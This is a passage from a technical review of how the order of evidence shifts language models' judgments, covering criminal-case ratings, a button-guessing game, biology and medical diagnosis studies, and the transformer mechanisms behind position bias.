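Bessis and colleagues tried three alternatives to their baseline system prompt, which described the model as a helpful assistant and gave the task instructions. In one, they cast the model as an impartial legal expert. In another, they told it to take its time and reason carefully. In the third, they also told it to be ready to justify its rating with specific details from the case.

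None of the three prompts removed the order effect in either model. With GPT-4o, the "reason carefully" prompt reduced the order gap by 0.32 points, from an average of about 1.5 across the two rating conditions, and the other two prompts made no reliable difference. With GPT-5.2, the "reason carefully" and legal-expert prompts left the gap about the same, while the prompt about justifying the rating increased it by 0.39 points, roughly doubling the baseline average of about 0.4. The legal-expert and justification prompts also made an intermediate rating raise GPT-5.2's final rating by more.

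The failure of the legal-expert prompt is less surprising given that actual judges showed the same biases as lay people. The other two system prompts asked for careful reasoning, but the model could not write it out because the question still told it to give only a number. Bessis and colleagues avoided chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write its reasoning before it answers, because the additional steps would overlap with the intermediate ratings they were studying. They therefore did not test whether written reasoning would reduce the order effect.

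All of these trials used a temperature of 1, the default. To check whether the results depended on that choice, Bessis and colleagues repeated the baseline trials at 0.2. If random sampling caused the order effect, the effect should shrink at the lower temperature. They averaged the ratings for each combination of case, order and rating condition. The averages at the two temperatures had a correlation of 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2.

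The check is convincing for GPT-4o but weak for GPT-5.2. Some cases look far more incriminating than others, and this accounts for most of the variation among the averages, so the correlation would stay high even if the order effect changed. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that removing the order effect entirely would have lowered the correlation to about 0.94 for GPT-4o but left it above 0.99 for GPT-5.2. Comparing the order gaps at the two temperatures directly would be a better test.

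Averaging GPT-4o's answers over many runs of the same prompt will not remove the order effect. Averaging cancels random variation between runs, but the order of the evidence pushes every run in the same direction.

Bessis and colleagues also acknowledge a confound in the design. Swapping the two parts changes both their order and their distance from the question, and the language model might give extra weight to any text near the question. They suggest adding filler text to distinguish between these explanations. Someone who pastes a case into a prompt gets a different answer either way, but the distinction matters for the comparison with people because the belief-adjustment model explains recency by the belief a person held before the last item arrived, not by distance from the question.

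Other differences between the human and model experiments are harder to remove. People read the cases in Polish, while the models read English translations. People also typically judged about six cases each, so an earlier case could influence a later one, whereas the models started afresh every time. These differences make the direction of the effects easier to compare than their exact size.

### When the question comes

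In the Polish cases, an extra rating increased recency for people and for both models. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, 2026), a broader comparison, varied whether a model gives its judgment while the evidence is arriving or only after all of it. In contrast to the Polish cases, it reports that many models diverge from human behaviour, with stronger biases in newer models than in their predecessors.

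Under the belief-adjustment model, "opposite" could mean that language models reverse the pattern it predicts for short, simple material, showing primacy when asked along the way and recency when asked only once. GPT-4o does not fit that reversed pattern, because it showed recency in both conditions, and more of it with an intermediate rating. The material could explain the difference, since a criminal case is complex and the belief-adjustment model predicts no switch to primacy for complex material.

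The listing for this workshop paper doesn't name the models or give effect sizes, so the divergence could be a fraction of a deciban or several decibans. The result is a good reason to test both response modes, but it can't yet be used to correct a particular forecast.

### A parameter for recency and primacy

A long series of evidence can show how quickly a piece's influence changes with its position, while a case with two parts can only show whether the first or the last has more influence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, studied this with a four-button game. One button shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, and the other three show each color half the time. The player presses a button and sees a color in each of 2 to 15 rounds, then tries to name the button that favors red. Some buttons may be unavailable in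 a given round.

Each red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one, compared with any other button, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, or 2.6 dB. Each green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, or −7 dB. A Bayesian adds up these weights and counts every round equally. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model of players' choices in which the weights can depend on position. After t rounds, the evidence from round u counts with a weight of:

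- exp[−β(t − u)] if β is positive
- 1 if β is zero
- exp[β(u − 1)] if β is negative

When β is positive, the latest evidence has full weight and older evidence counts for progressively less, which is a recency effect. With β = 0.1, evidence from the previous round counts for 90% of its original value, and evidence from ten rounds ago counts for 37%. A negative β means primacy, with full weight on the first observation and progressively less on later ones.

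For people, the fitted value was 0.081, based on 46 players with 100 games each. In a 15-round game, that gives the first observation about a third of the weight of the last. Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models at both low and high reasoning effort, meaning how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Model | β, low effort | β, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.037 | −0.005 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.101 | −0.019 |
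| gpt-oss-120b | −0.089 | −0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2.337 | −0.047 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.071 | −0.037 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.255 | −0.056 |
| Grok 3 mini | −0.012 | 0.013 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.224 | −0.020 |

With more reasoning, all eight models were closer to equal weighting than people were. The remaining values are small, but their effect compounds over a long game. Gemini 2.5 Flash's value of −0.056 would give the fifteenth observation less than half the weight of the first. Differences of a few thousandths mean little, since the same procedure gave −0.004 for a simulated player that follows the optimal strategy.

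Without extended reasoning, the models showed no common direction. Guiomar and colleagues fitted 28 models in this condition, including the eight at low effort, and β was positive for 14 and negative for 14. For example, it was −0.032 for Claude Sonnet 4, −0.254 for GPT-4o mini and 0.640 for Llama 4 Maverick. Recency is therefore not a general property of language models, even though both OpenAI models showed it in the criminal cases.

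The most extreme values of β need caution. Another fitted parameter indicates that the final choices of gpt-oss-20b at low effort depended only weakly on the evidence. Nearly random choices give little information about how a player weights early and late evidence, and Guiomar and colleagues warn against reading much into β in such cases. The model's β of −2.337 is therefore only weak evidence that it gave its second observation a tenth of the weight of its first and almost ignored the rest.

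One of their examples illustrates this model's early commitment. In a 15-round game, button C gave red on its first four presses, but the evidence later shifted toward button A. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b mentioned only that C had been red twice and chose C. At high effort, it listed every round, counted three reds in four presses for A and five in seven for C, and chose A. Comparing the proportions of red is not Bayes' rule, but here it gives the same choice, since the correct probabilities are about 44% for A and 29% for C.

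The game asks for a choice after every observation, much like the step-by-step response mode, and each observation is simple. The belief-adjustment model predicts recency under these conditions when the series is short. People showed recency, as predicted, while the models at high effort weighted the observations roughly equally, with a slight lean toward primacy. The comparison is imperfect because Guiomar and colleagues recorded button presses and never asked for probabilities.

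More importantly, nobody reversed the evidence in this game. Players chose which button to press, so their strategy affected the order of the evidence. β is an estimate of how they weighted that evidence, and some other habit could influence the estimate. Guiomar and colleagues reduced this risk by including a separate parameter for pressing the same button again and by checking that their method could recover known parameters from simulated games. Still, reversing a fixed set of evidence, as in the criminal cases, shows an order effect more directly.

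### Whether newer models are more sensitive to order

Bessis and colleagues found a smaller order effect in the newer of their two models, while Cekinmez and colleagues reported stronger biases in newer models. These findings can both be right, because the first compares two models from one developer on six cases, and a general trend toward stronger biases could easily have exceptions. GPT-5.2 also differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides its release date, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one change.

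Reasoning is the most likely complication in comparing old models with new ones. In the button game, increasing the reasoning effort of the same model brought β closer to zero in seven of eight cases, a change that the model's age cannot explain. New models might therefore appear less sensitive than old ones when they can reason at length, but more sensitive when they must give a number immediately. Size also seems to predict sensitivity poorly. Among 19 open models that Guiomar and colleagues analysed, size, architecture and type of training together explained only about 22% of the variation in β.

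Research on position bias suggests that reasoning makes models less sensitive to order, although it mostly concerns picking an answer or finding a fact rather than estimating a probability. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) covers multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents, in five languages. The bias was pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost absent in models that reason at length. Simply telling a model to reason step by step also consistently reduced the bias.

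But a model can recognize the relevant evidence, reason about it and still give an answer that depends on the order. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test in which models compare an original machine learning research design with a version that contains a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position biases, even though it identified the flaw in its explanation in 92% of the cases where it chose correctly. Several models also reported less confidence and wrote longer reasoning traces when the original design came second. This pattern was visible in GPT-5.5 but much weaker in GPT-5.4, so the later version was not less sensitive to order.

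Asking for an intermediate rating also affects how newer models compare with older ones. In the criminal cases, GPT-5.2's order gap was about a fifth of GPT-4o's when the models gave one rating and about a third when they gave two. If another pair of models differed more in how they respond to intermediate ratings, the newer model could have a smaller order gap than the older one in one format and a larger gap in the other.

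Another possibility is that newer models respond more strongly to evidence in general. In the belief-adjustment model, the order gap for two conflicting items is the product of the fractions of the available distance by which each item moves the belief. If an older model moves by 30% for each item, its order gap is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percentage points. A newer model that moves by 50% has a gap of 25 points, although both models follow the same rule. The newer model's larger gap may simply result from being better at recognizing strong evidence.

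To test this, researchers would have to report how much each item changes a model's answer as well as how much the final answers differ. Bessis and colleagues collected intermediate ratings that could show part of this, but analysed only the final ones. Comparing the two would show whether GPT-5.2 has a smaller order gap because early and late evidence affect its ratings more equally, or because neither part of the case changes them much.

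## Evidence order in scientific, medical and news tasks

Forecasters and doctors read longer and messier evidence than the two blocks in the criminal cases or the two colours in the button game. Studies of such evidence give very different impressions of how much order matters. In biology, moving one strong result to the front of the evidence changed the forecasts of two leading models by less than 0.3 dB on average. In medicine, reordering the findings changed up to 53% of diagnoses. Much of this difference arises because the studies counted different things as an order effect.

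### One strong result among ten

Igoe and colleagues took their biological hypotheses from EDB-Bio, a benchmark they built from published results on cancer drugs, gene knockouts and human genetics. A typical hypothesis is that the drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments, such as the same drug lowering the gene's activity in lung cells and raising it in skin cells. The result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis is withheld, and the model gives the probability that this result supports the hypothesis.

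The test for position effects used lists of ten results. One result was highly relevant and supported the hypothesis, and it appeared 1st, 4th, 7th or 10th. The other nine were neutral filler, always in the same order. The order bias is the model's log-odds when the strong result comes first, minus its average log-odds when that result comes 4th, 7th or 10th, so a positive number means primacy. The test covered 256 hypotheses from each of the three fields.

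Three of the models in the table are versions of Ibis0, which Igoe and colleagues trained on EDB-Bio from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two versions write a probability as text, one after a reasoning trace, and their training rewarded low Brier scores. The third, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at high reasoning effort.

| Model | Order bias (dB) | 95% interval | Same shift starting from 50% |
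|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | +5.8 points |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | +4.0 points |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | +1.2 points |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | +1.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | −0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | −1.6 points |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | −1.6 points |

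Only the classifier's bias reaches I. J. Good's minimum of 1 dB. Claude Opus 5 gives slightly more weight to later evidence, and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't clearly favor earlier or later evidence.

The belief-adjustment model does not easily explain the primacy in the first four rows. If filler counts neither for nor against the hypothesis, it does not change the belief, so the position of the strong result should make no difference in a series this short. If the reader averages the evidence instead, filler that comes after the strong result dilutes it, which would produce recency.

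Large shifts in opposite directions can also average out to near zero. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is almost three times as wide as the one for Claude Opus 5, although both models saw the same hypotheses. The intervals imply that the shift on a single hypothesis has a standard deviation of roughly 3.7 dB for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.3 dB for Claude, so GPT-5.6 Sol's individual forecasts probably move more even though its average bias is smaller. Some of that movement is run-to-run noise, and a few answers close to 0% or 100% could account for a lot of it, because small changes in probability there are large in decibans.

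A test that compares only the first and last positions can also miss an order bias. When Ibis0 answered without reasoning, the strong result had about as much influence in 10th place as in 1st, and less in between.

### Supporting and refuting results together

A second probe tests whether models combine conflicting evidence consistently. Igoe and colleagues took the clearest supporting result for a hypothesis and made a copy that pointed the other way, for example by changing a rise in gene activity to an equal fall. They measured how far each result moved the model's belief on its own, and then how far the pair moved it. If the weights of evidence simply add up, the pair's weight should equal the sum of the two:

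discrepancy = | weight of pair − (weight of supporting result + weight of refuting result) |

Suppose the supporting result alone moves a model's probability from 50% to 80% (+6 dB), and the refuting result alone moves it from 50% to 33% (−3 dB). Together, they should move it from 50% to 67% (+3 dB). If the model outputs 50% instead, the discrepancy is 3 dB.

The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so this result is not an order effect. They left out the genetics hypotheses because their source catalogue records associations that were found, but not those that were looked for and not found.

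| Model | Discrepancy (dB) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 7.54 | 6.03 to 9.04 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 4.16 | 3.76 to 4.55 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 2.87 | 2.58 to 3.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.55 | 1.27 to 1.85 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.98 | 0.80 to 1.15 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.94 | 0.75 to 1.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.75 |

For most of these models, the discrepancy is several times the order bias, so a check that only shuffles the evidence would miss the larger inconsistency. A discrepancy isn't always a mistake, though. The two results report opposite outcomes of the same experiment, so a careful reader might trust neither, and that reader's weights would not add up either.

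### Accuracy, training and reasoning

The classifier was the most accurate version of Ibis0, with a Brier score of 0.177, and it had the largest order bias of any model in the probe. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no average order bias and the smallest discrepancy, but its Brier score was no better than that of a constant 50% forecast.

The classifier's order bias is partly a result of its strong reactions to all evidence. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each model's updates with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported, and found that every model's updates were too large on average. Multiplying the classifier's updates by 0.41 would correct this and reduce its order bias to about 0.4 dB, which would still be the largest in the group. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the multiplier is 0.13, which would reduce its bias from 0.69 dB to about 0.1 dB. Strong reactions to all evidence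 can also account for part of a large order gap in comparisons between old and new models.

Training seems to have reduced the bias of the version that writes a number immediately, from 0.69 dB to 0.18 dB, but the interval around the first figure is wide enough that the true reduction could be small. Training reduced the discrepancy much more, from 7.54 dB to 0.94 dB. The classifier's discrepancy fell much less, and it had more order bias than the untrained model, so training a model to give accurate probabilities does not by itself make it insensitive to order.

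Adding a reasoning trace shifted the order bias toward later evidence by 0.49 dB in Qwen3 and 0.45 dB in Ibis0. Igoe and colleagues describe this as a reduction in bias, which is right for Qwen3. In Ibis0, however, the bias went from +0.18 dB to −0.27 dB, so a small primacy effect became a slightly larger recency effect. A shift toward later evidence reduces bias only if the model starts with a large enough primacy effect.

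### Shuffled findings in medical diagnosis

Two medical studies from autumn 2026 report much larger effects. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,050 published case reports into a diagnostic task. The model sees ten possible diagnoses and then receives one finding at a time, about 26 per case. After each finding it either waits for the next one or gives a diagnosis, which ends the case.

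For each case, three other language models had agreed on the earliest point at which the findings are enough to identify the correct diagnosis. This sufficiency point comes, on average, at the 21st finding. Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings before that point into up to four orders and kthe rest in place. They counted the outcome as changed if the two orders led to different diagnoses, or if the model gave a diagnosis in one order and none in the other.

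Across nine models, reordering changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of outcomes. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a model that answers after the 8th of 26 findings does so without the other 18, and a different order can give it different evidence. For example, it may diagnose an infection if the fever and raised white cell count come early, but a tumour if the weight loss comes early instead.

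Models often answered before the sufficiency point. In the original order, the share of cases in which they did so ranged from 15.8% for Kimi-K2.5 to 99.1% for Qwen3-8B. When Feng and colleagues turned on reasoning for seven of the models, all seven answered early in at least 94% of cases. Reasoning can therefore make a model less sensitive to the order of a fixed set of evidence, as it did for Qwen3 in the biology probe, but still make an interactive system more dependent on order because it answers sooner.

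A fairer comparison uses only the pairs in which the model had not answered before the sufficiency point in either order, so that it had seen the same findings in both. Outcomes then differed between orders in 6.2% to 20.6% of cases for eight of the models. (The ninth, Qwen3-8B, met this condition in only seven cases.) This is a selected group, since it excludes every case in which the model answered early. Blocking early answers in every order would be a cleaner test. Feng and colleagues blocked them in the original order, and accuracy on the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points.

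They also varied when misleading evidence arrived. In 318 cases, they inserted a strong or weak version of a finding that supported a wrong diagnosis. The strong version raised the probability of that diagnosis by a median of 20.2 percentage points more than the weak version when the finding came early, 24.1 points more just before the sufficiency point and 26.1 points more just after it. The belief-adjustment model would predict something like this, because a reader who has nearly ruled out a diagnosis has more room to raise its probability. The comparison is loose, however, because the models had read different amounts of evidence at each point.

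### Reversing the most useful facts

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) used 100 cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the full record. The main text names the model as GPT-5.5, but the appendix names it as DeepSeek V3.2. The model first reviewed each completed case, without being told the diagnosis, and ranked the six most useful facts. Ling then asked for a diagnosis after the first fact, after the first two, and so on up to six, each time in a new conversation. Across all six stages, 70.3% of the diagnoses were correct when the most useful fact came first, compared with 44.3% when the order was reversed.

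Both figures are averages over all six stages, but the model has the same evidence in both orders only at the last stage. After two facts, it has seen the two most useful ones in the first order and the two least useful in the second. If the most useful fact were enough for a correct diagnosis, the model would be correct at all six stages in the first order, but in the second it might be correct only at the sixth. Average accuracy would then fall from 100% to 17% even though the final diagnosis was the same.

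A similar pattern appeared in the case of a 44-year-old woman with a long-standing lump on her shin. The most useful fact was that the lump dimpled when pressed, a sign of a harmless growth called a dermatofibroma. When that fact came first, the model was right at every stage. When it came last, the model was right from the fourth stage onward. Reversing the order halved the average accuracy for this case but didn't change the final answer.

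Most of the 26-point drop may therefore reflect how soon the useful facts arrive. This timing matters to a doctor who has to act before all the tests are back, but it isn't an evidence-order effect. Showing such an effect would require the accuracy after all six facts are given in reverse order, which the results don't include.

A better example comes from the same patient, in another part of the experiment where the model had to request facts itself. It obtained only three: shaving irritated the lump, the lump didn't hurt, and it was on her shin. The model gave the wrong diagnosis when the facts were in the order it had received them, and the right one when the same facts were reranked. The new order may have caused the change, or the model might have changed its answer even if Ling had sent the first prompt again.

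### Why a same-order control is needed

Measuring how often reordering evidence changes a model's answer requires knowing how often the answer changes when the order stays the same. Suppose a model chooses diagnosis A in 80% of runs and diagnosis B in the other 20%, whatever the order. Two runs will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. In a study that ran each order once, reordering would appear to change 32% of diagnoses even though order had no effect.

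Neither medical study reran its original order alongside the reordered cases. This matters for a count of changed diagnoses, because every random change adds to it. The biology probe had no such reruns either, but this matters less because it averages signed differences. Random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out and mainly widen the intervals.

Feng and colleagues ran tests that can partly fill the gap. For five models, they kept the findings in the same order and added an irrelevant sentence, a repeat of one finding, or a paraphrase of one. The table shows the percentage of outcomes that changed.

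| Model | Findings reordered | Irrelevant text added | Finding repeated | Paraphrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.4 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0 | 27.0 | 31.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 32.1 | 18.7 | 21.6 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.5 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 31.5 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reordering the findings changed only slightly more outcomes than an irrelevant remark about the weather might have. For Qwen3.8-27B, it changed more than four times as many, so order clearly affected that model's outcomes, although early stopping may be the reason. The added text may itself change some outcomes, so these columns probably overstate the noise a little. When Feng and colleagues changed only the letters assigned to the ten diagnoses, between 9.7% and 28.8% of outcomes changed.

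In the study's baselines, which had no added text or assistance, Kimi-K2.6 answered too early in 17.0% of cases in one part and 49.6% in another. Different settings or cases may explain some of the gap, but it is another reason to be cautious about attributing a change to reordering unless both orders were tested under identical conditions.

In one check, on how the model ranked the facts, Ling compared the effect of reordering the list with the variation between reruns. The model chose the same top fact in 79% to 80% of 100 cases when it ranked the same list again, and in 77% when Ling changed the order first. The top fact therefore changed in 23% of cases after reordering, only two or three points more than in the reruns, and a difference that small can't be distinguished from chance with 100 cases.

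The model's diagnoses were not fully repeatable either, even at temperature zero. When Ling repeated prompts exactly, about one diagnosis in ten switched between right and wrong. In a separate test, the model spread probabilities over a fixed list of diagnoses, and its leading diagnosis changed in 37.5% to 52.9% of comparisons with identical evidence. Feng and colleagues found as much change after shuffling, though the two studies used different models and asked for the diagnoses in different ways.

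### Small shifts in probability and large changes in decisions

At the sufficiency point, Feng and colleagues also compared the probabilities that a model gave to the ten diagnoses in the two orders. They read these from the token probabilities and measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) ln[P(y) / M(y)] + ½ Σ Q(y) ln[Q(y) / M(y)]

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average. The result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 0.69 when they do not overlap. Eight of the models averaged between 0.009 and 0.044, which Feng and colleagues take to mean that beliefs were similar even though the outcomes often differed.

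This can happen because a decision turns a continuous probability into a choice. A model that puts 51% on one diagnosis and 49% on another can reverse its answer after a shift of two points. A trader who buys a contract whenever the forecast is above 60% will buy at 64% but not at 59%, a difference of about 1 dB. A move from 80% to 95% is more than 6 dB but doesn't change that trader's decision. The number of decisions that flip depends mainly on how many forecasts lie close to the threshold.

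The medical task also requires the model to make two decisions, which diagnosis to choose and whether to give it yet. The order could change the model's willingness to answer without changing its probabilities for the ten diagnoses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the most disagreement among the matched pairs, at 20.6%, and gave no answer in 37% of cases in the original order, so some of its disagreements may be between a diagnosis and no diagnosis.

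It is less certain that beliefs were similar in the cases where the outcome changed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is small even for shifts most people would call large. If reversing the order changes the probabilities of two diagnoses from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%, the divergence is only 0.02. A mean also doesn't show how the divergence is distributed across pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a mean divergence of 0.015. If all of it came from the fifth of pairs that disagreed, the leading diagnosis in each of those pairs could have dropped from about 69% to 31%. To settle this, Feng and colleagues would have to report the divergence separately for the pairs that disagreed.

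### News reports

A forecasting system that searches the web has an extra difficulty because several articles often repeat one claim. Suppose a news agency reports that recruitment for the cancer trial is ahead of schedule, and two newspapers copy the report. If the claim multiplies the odds by 4, a forecaster who starts at 50% should end at 80%. If the forecaster treats the three articles as independent, they multiply the odds by 4 three times and end at 98%. The error is 12 dB, many times larger than any order bias in the biology probe.

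Even when a system leaves the arithmetic to ordinary code, the code will multiply the odds twice if the model lists two reports of the same claim as separate factors. The order of the articles could also affect how large a multiplier the model gives each factor.

The medical cases provide some indirect evidence about repetition. In the table above, repeating a finding word for word changed diagnoses about as often as adding irrelevant text did, and at most five percentage points more often. These counts do not show whether the repeated finding became more persuasive. News reports also rarely repeat each other word for word, and a copied claim could look like independent confirmation when it appears in different wording and in a different outlet.

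No published test appears to have shuffled the articles given to a forecasting system and compared the results with reruns in the original order. The biology results suggest that the average shift could be small for a leading model that reads everything before it answers. The medical results suggest a larger effect if the system can stop searching once it is confident. A direct test would have to keep the date on every article, so that shuffling doesn't hide the order of events, and have the model read the full set in every run. It would also need several runs of each order, including the original.

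## Why order reaches the answer inside a language model

Shuffling the evidence can change a forecast only if the model's calculations depend on where each item appears. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose calculations depend on position in two ways. A transformer passes information only forward through the text, and it encodes the position of each token.

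### From the prompt to the answer

A transformer produces an answer in these steps:

1. The software splits the prompt into tokens and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers.
2. Each token gathers information from other tokens, a process called attention. The model scores how relevant token j is to token i and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A causal mask sets the weight of every token after i to zero.
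3. The model adds this information to the token's existing vector. The path that carries the old vector forward is called a residual connection.
4. A small network processes each token's vector separately.
5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4, often dozens of times, and then uses the last token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token.

In the cancer trial example, if the recruitment news comes first, the model processes it without access to the rival drug's approval, then processes the approval with access to the recruitment news. Swapping the facts reverses this. The model therefore uses different vectors at the last token in the two orders, and its design doesn't guarantee the same probability.

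The other component is the position encoding, which affects the scores in step 2. A common type, rotary position encoding (RoPE), rotates the vectors used to compute each score by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Another type, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance from the score. Reordering the evidence changes these distances.

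*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that only the causal mask and the position encoding make a model treat a token differently depending on where it stands. But removing both, *Set-LLM* (2025) notes, produces a model that ignores all word order. Such a model could not distinguish "the regulator approved the rival" from "the rival approved the regulator".

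### What favours early and late tokens

The causal mask gives early tokens more influence, and the effect grows with the number of layers. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token draws a third of its information from each. In the second layer, all three vectors it draws on already contain information from token 1, so token 1's share rises above a third. Residual connections counteract this effect by preserving what was already at the last position. The table shows the share of the last token's information that comes from each position.

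| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, half of each vector carried forward | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a model with only attention, and with some limits on the size of its parameters, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added. Real models don't behave like that, and residual connections are probably the main reason. The last row of the table already has the U shape that researchers often find in real models, with the least influence in the middle.

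Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U shape in an untrained 24-layer network with random parameters. Removing RoPE made almost no difference to the untrained network. The trained version still had the U shape, along with spikes of influence at the boundaries between documents. Chowdhury doesn't claim that training or a better design could never overcome it.

In trained models, position encodings that favour nearby tokens further increase the influence of late text. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined the mask, the residual connections and the encoding in one formula and compared its predictions with measured influence in ten open models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the predicted and measured patterns was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a formula without residual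 connections. When they strengthened or weakened the attention step in six models, the pattern shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

Influence here means how much a small change to a token's vector would change the probability of the next token. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how influence relates to performance on a task, and its connection to forecasts is even less direct. Evidence usually sits between the instructions and the question, so a U shape over the whole prompt doesn't show which piece of evidence will count most. One result does fit the U shape. When Ibis0 answered the biology questions without reasoning, the strong result counted most when it came first or last. But models with broadly similar designs lean in opposite directions. In the button game, they split evenly between primacy and recency. Differences in training probably explain much of this,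 though that is conjecture.

### Changing the mask and the positions

The best evidence that these components cause order effects comes from changing them in a working model. Wang and colleagues let the documents in a prompt attend to each other in both directions, but kept the causal mask inside each document so that word order still counted. They also assigned each document a position based on how much attention it received instead of its place in the prompt. They proved that, with both changes, the output does not depend on the order of the documents.

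They tested this by having models pick the better of two answers to a reasoning problem. Llama-3-70B was right 87.8% of the time when the better answer came first and 80.3% when it came second. With the changes, it was right 87.6% of the time in either order. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) obtains the same guarantee with a similar change to the mask and the positions. The task involves position bias in choosing an answer, not in judging a probability, and the models are from 2024 or earlier. But the evidence for a probability judgment has to pass through the same two components.

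In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B predict the next observation from 16 earlier ones, presented in various orders. They changed only the position numbers. When the numbering restarted at each observation, the variance across orders fell by a factor of about 21, but the predictions became slightly worse. The remaining variance could come from the causal mask, which they left in place.

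Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found no order effect in the one without a position encoding. They conclude that the encoding, not the architecture, causes the effect. That conclusion is too strong for ordinary language models. The small transformers pooled information in a way that ignored order unless an encoding supplied it. An ordinary language model answers from the last token under a causal mask, which distinguishes early from late tokens even without a position encoding.

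### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, a forecaster who gives every order of the observations the same probability (a property called exchangeability) behaves like a Bayesian learning about a hidden quantity, such as a drug's true success rate.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is easier to test. Under this property, a person's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they might make after the next observation, weighted by how likely each one is. If they expect their forecast to rise on average, they should already have raised it. Suppose two of three patients have recovered, and a Bayesian who started with no idea of the recovery rate gives the next patient a 60% chance. If that patient recovers, the forecast for the one after rises to 67%, and if not, it falls to 50%. The average is 0.6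 × 67% + 0.4 × 50% = 60%, which matches the current forecast.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this property to test Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their example, a company halfway through a headache drug trial asks a model to fill in the remaining patients' results. If the model's predictions drift as it generates these results, the conclusion can depend on which patient it fills in first.

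Their experiments used simpler data. After 50 simulated coin flips, most models continued the sequence for another 25 flips without clear drift, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more common when the models continued for 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short texts about symptoms and disease.

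A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps, so some failures over long sequences are unsurprising. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short sequences and removed outliers. Their results show that these models did not treat the data as exchangeable, but they don't show how much reordering a given set of evidence would change a forecast. They also provide little evidence about current models that reason at length, which often handle explicit Bayesian calculations exactly.

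### Averaging over orders

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models violate exchangeability, but argue that they can still predict well. The usual score for a sequence of predictions depends only on the probability the model gave to each actual next token, given the earlier text in its original order. It doesn't directly penalise a model whose predictions change when that text is reordered. A model could therefore score well by being close to the Bayesian answer on average across orders, even if it deviates in any single order. Language models are trained on the same kind of score, so training may favour this pattern, but that inference is conjecture.

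Their measurements on simple data fit this view. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were only 0.020 bits per flip worse than those of a Bayesian reference. But coin flips have a known correct answer to compare with. For an ordinary forecasting question, the average over orders could be wrong too.

What does hold for any model is that averaging the forecasts over orders improves the score compared with picking an order at random. Log loss, the usual training score, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The logarithm curves downward, so by Jensen's inequality:

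ln[(p₁ + p₂)/2] ≥ ½ ln(p₁) + ½ ln(p₂)

The log loss of the averaged forecast is therefore never higher than the average of the two separate losses. Suppose a model gives 80% in one order and 40% in the other:

| | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First order, 80% | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| Second order, 40% | 0.916 | 0.511 |
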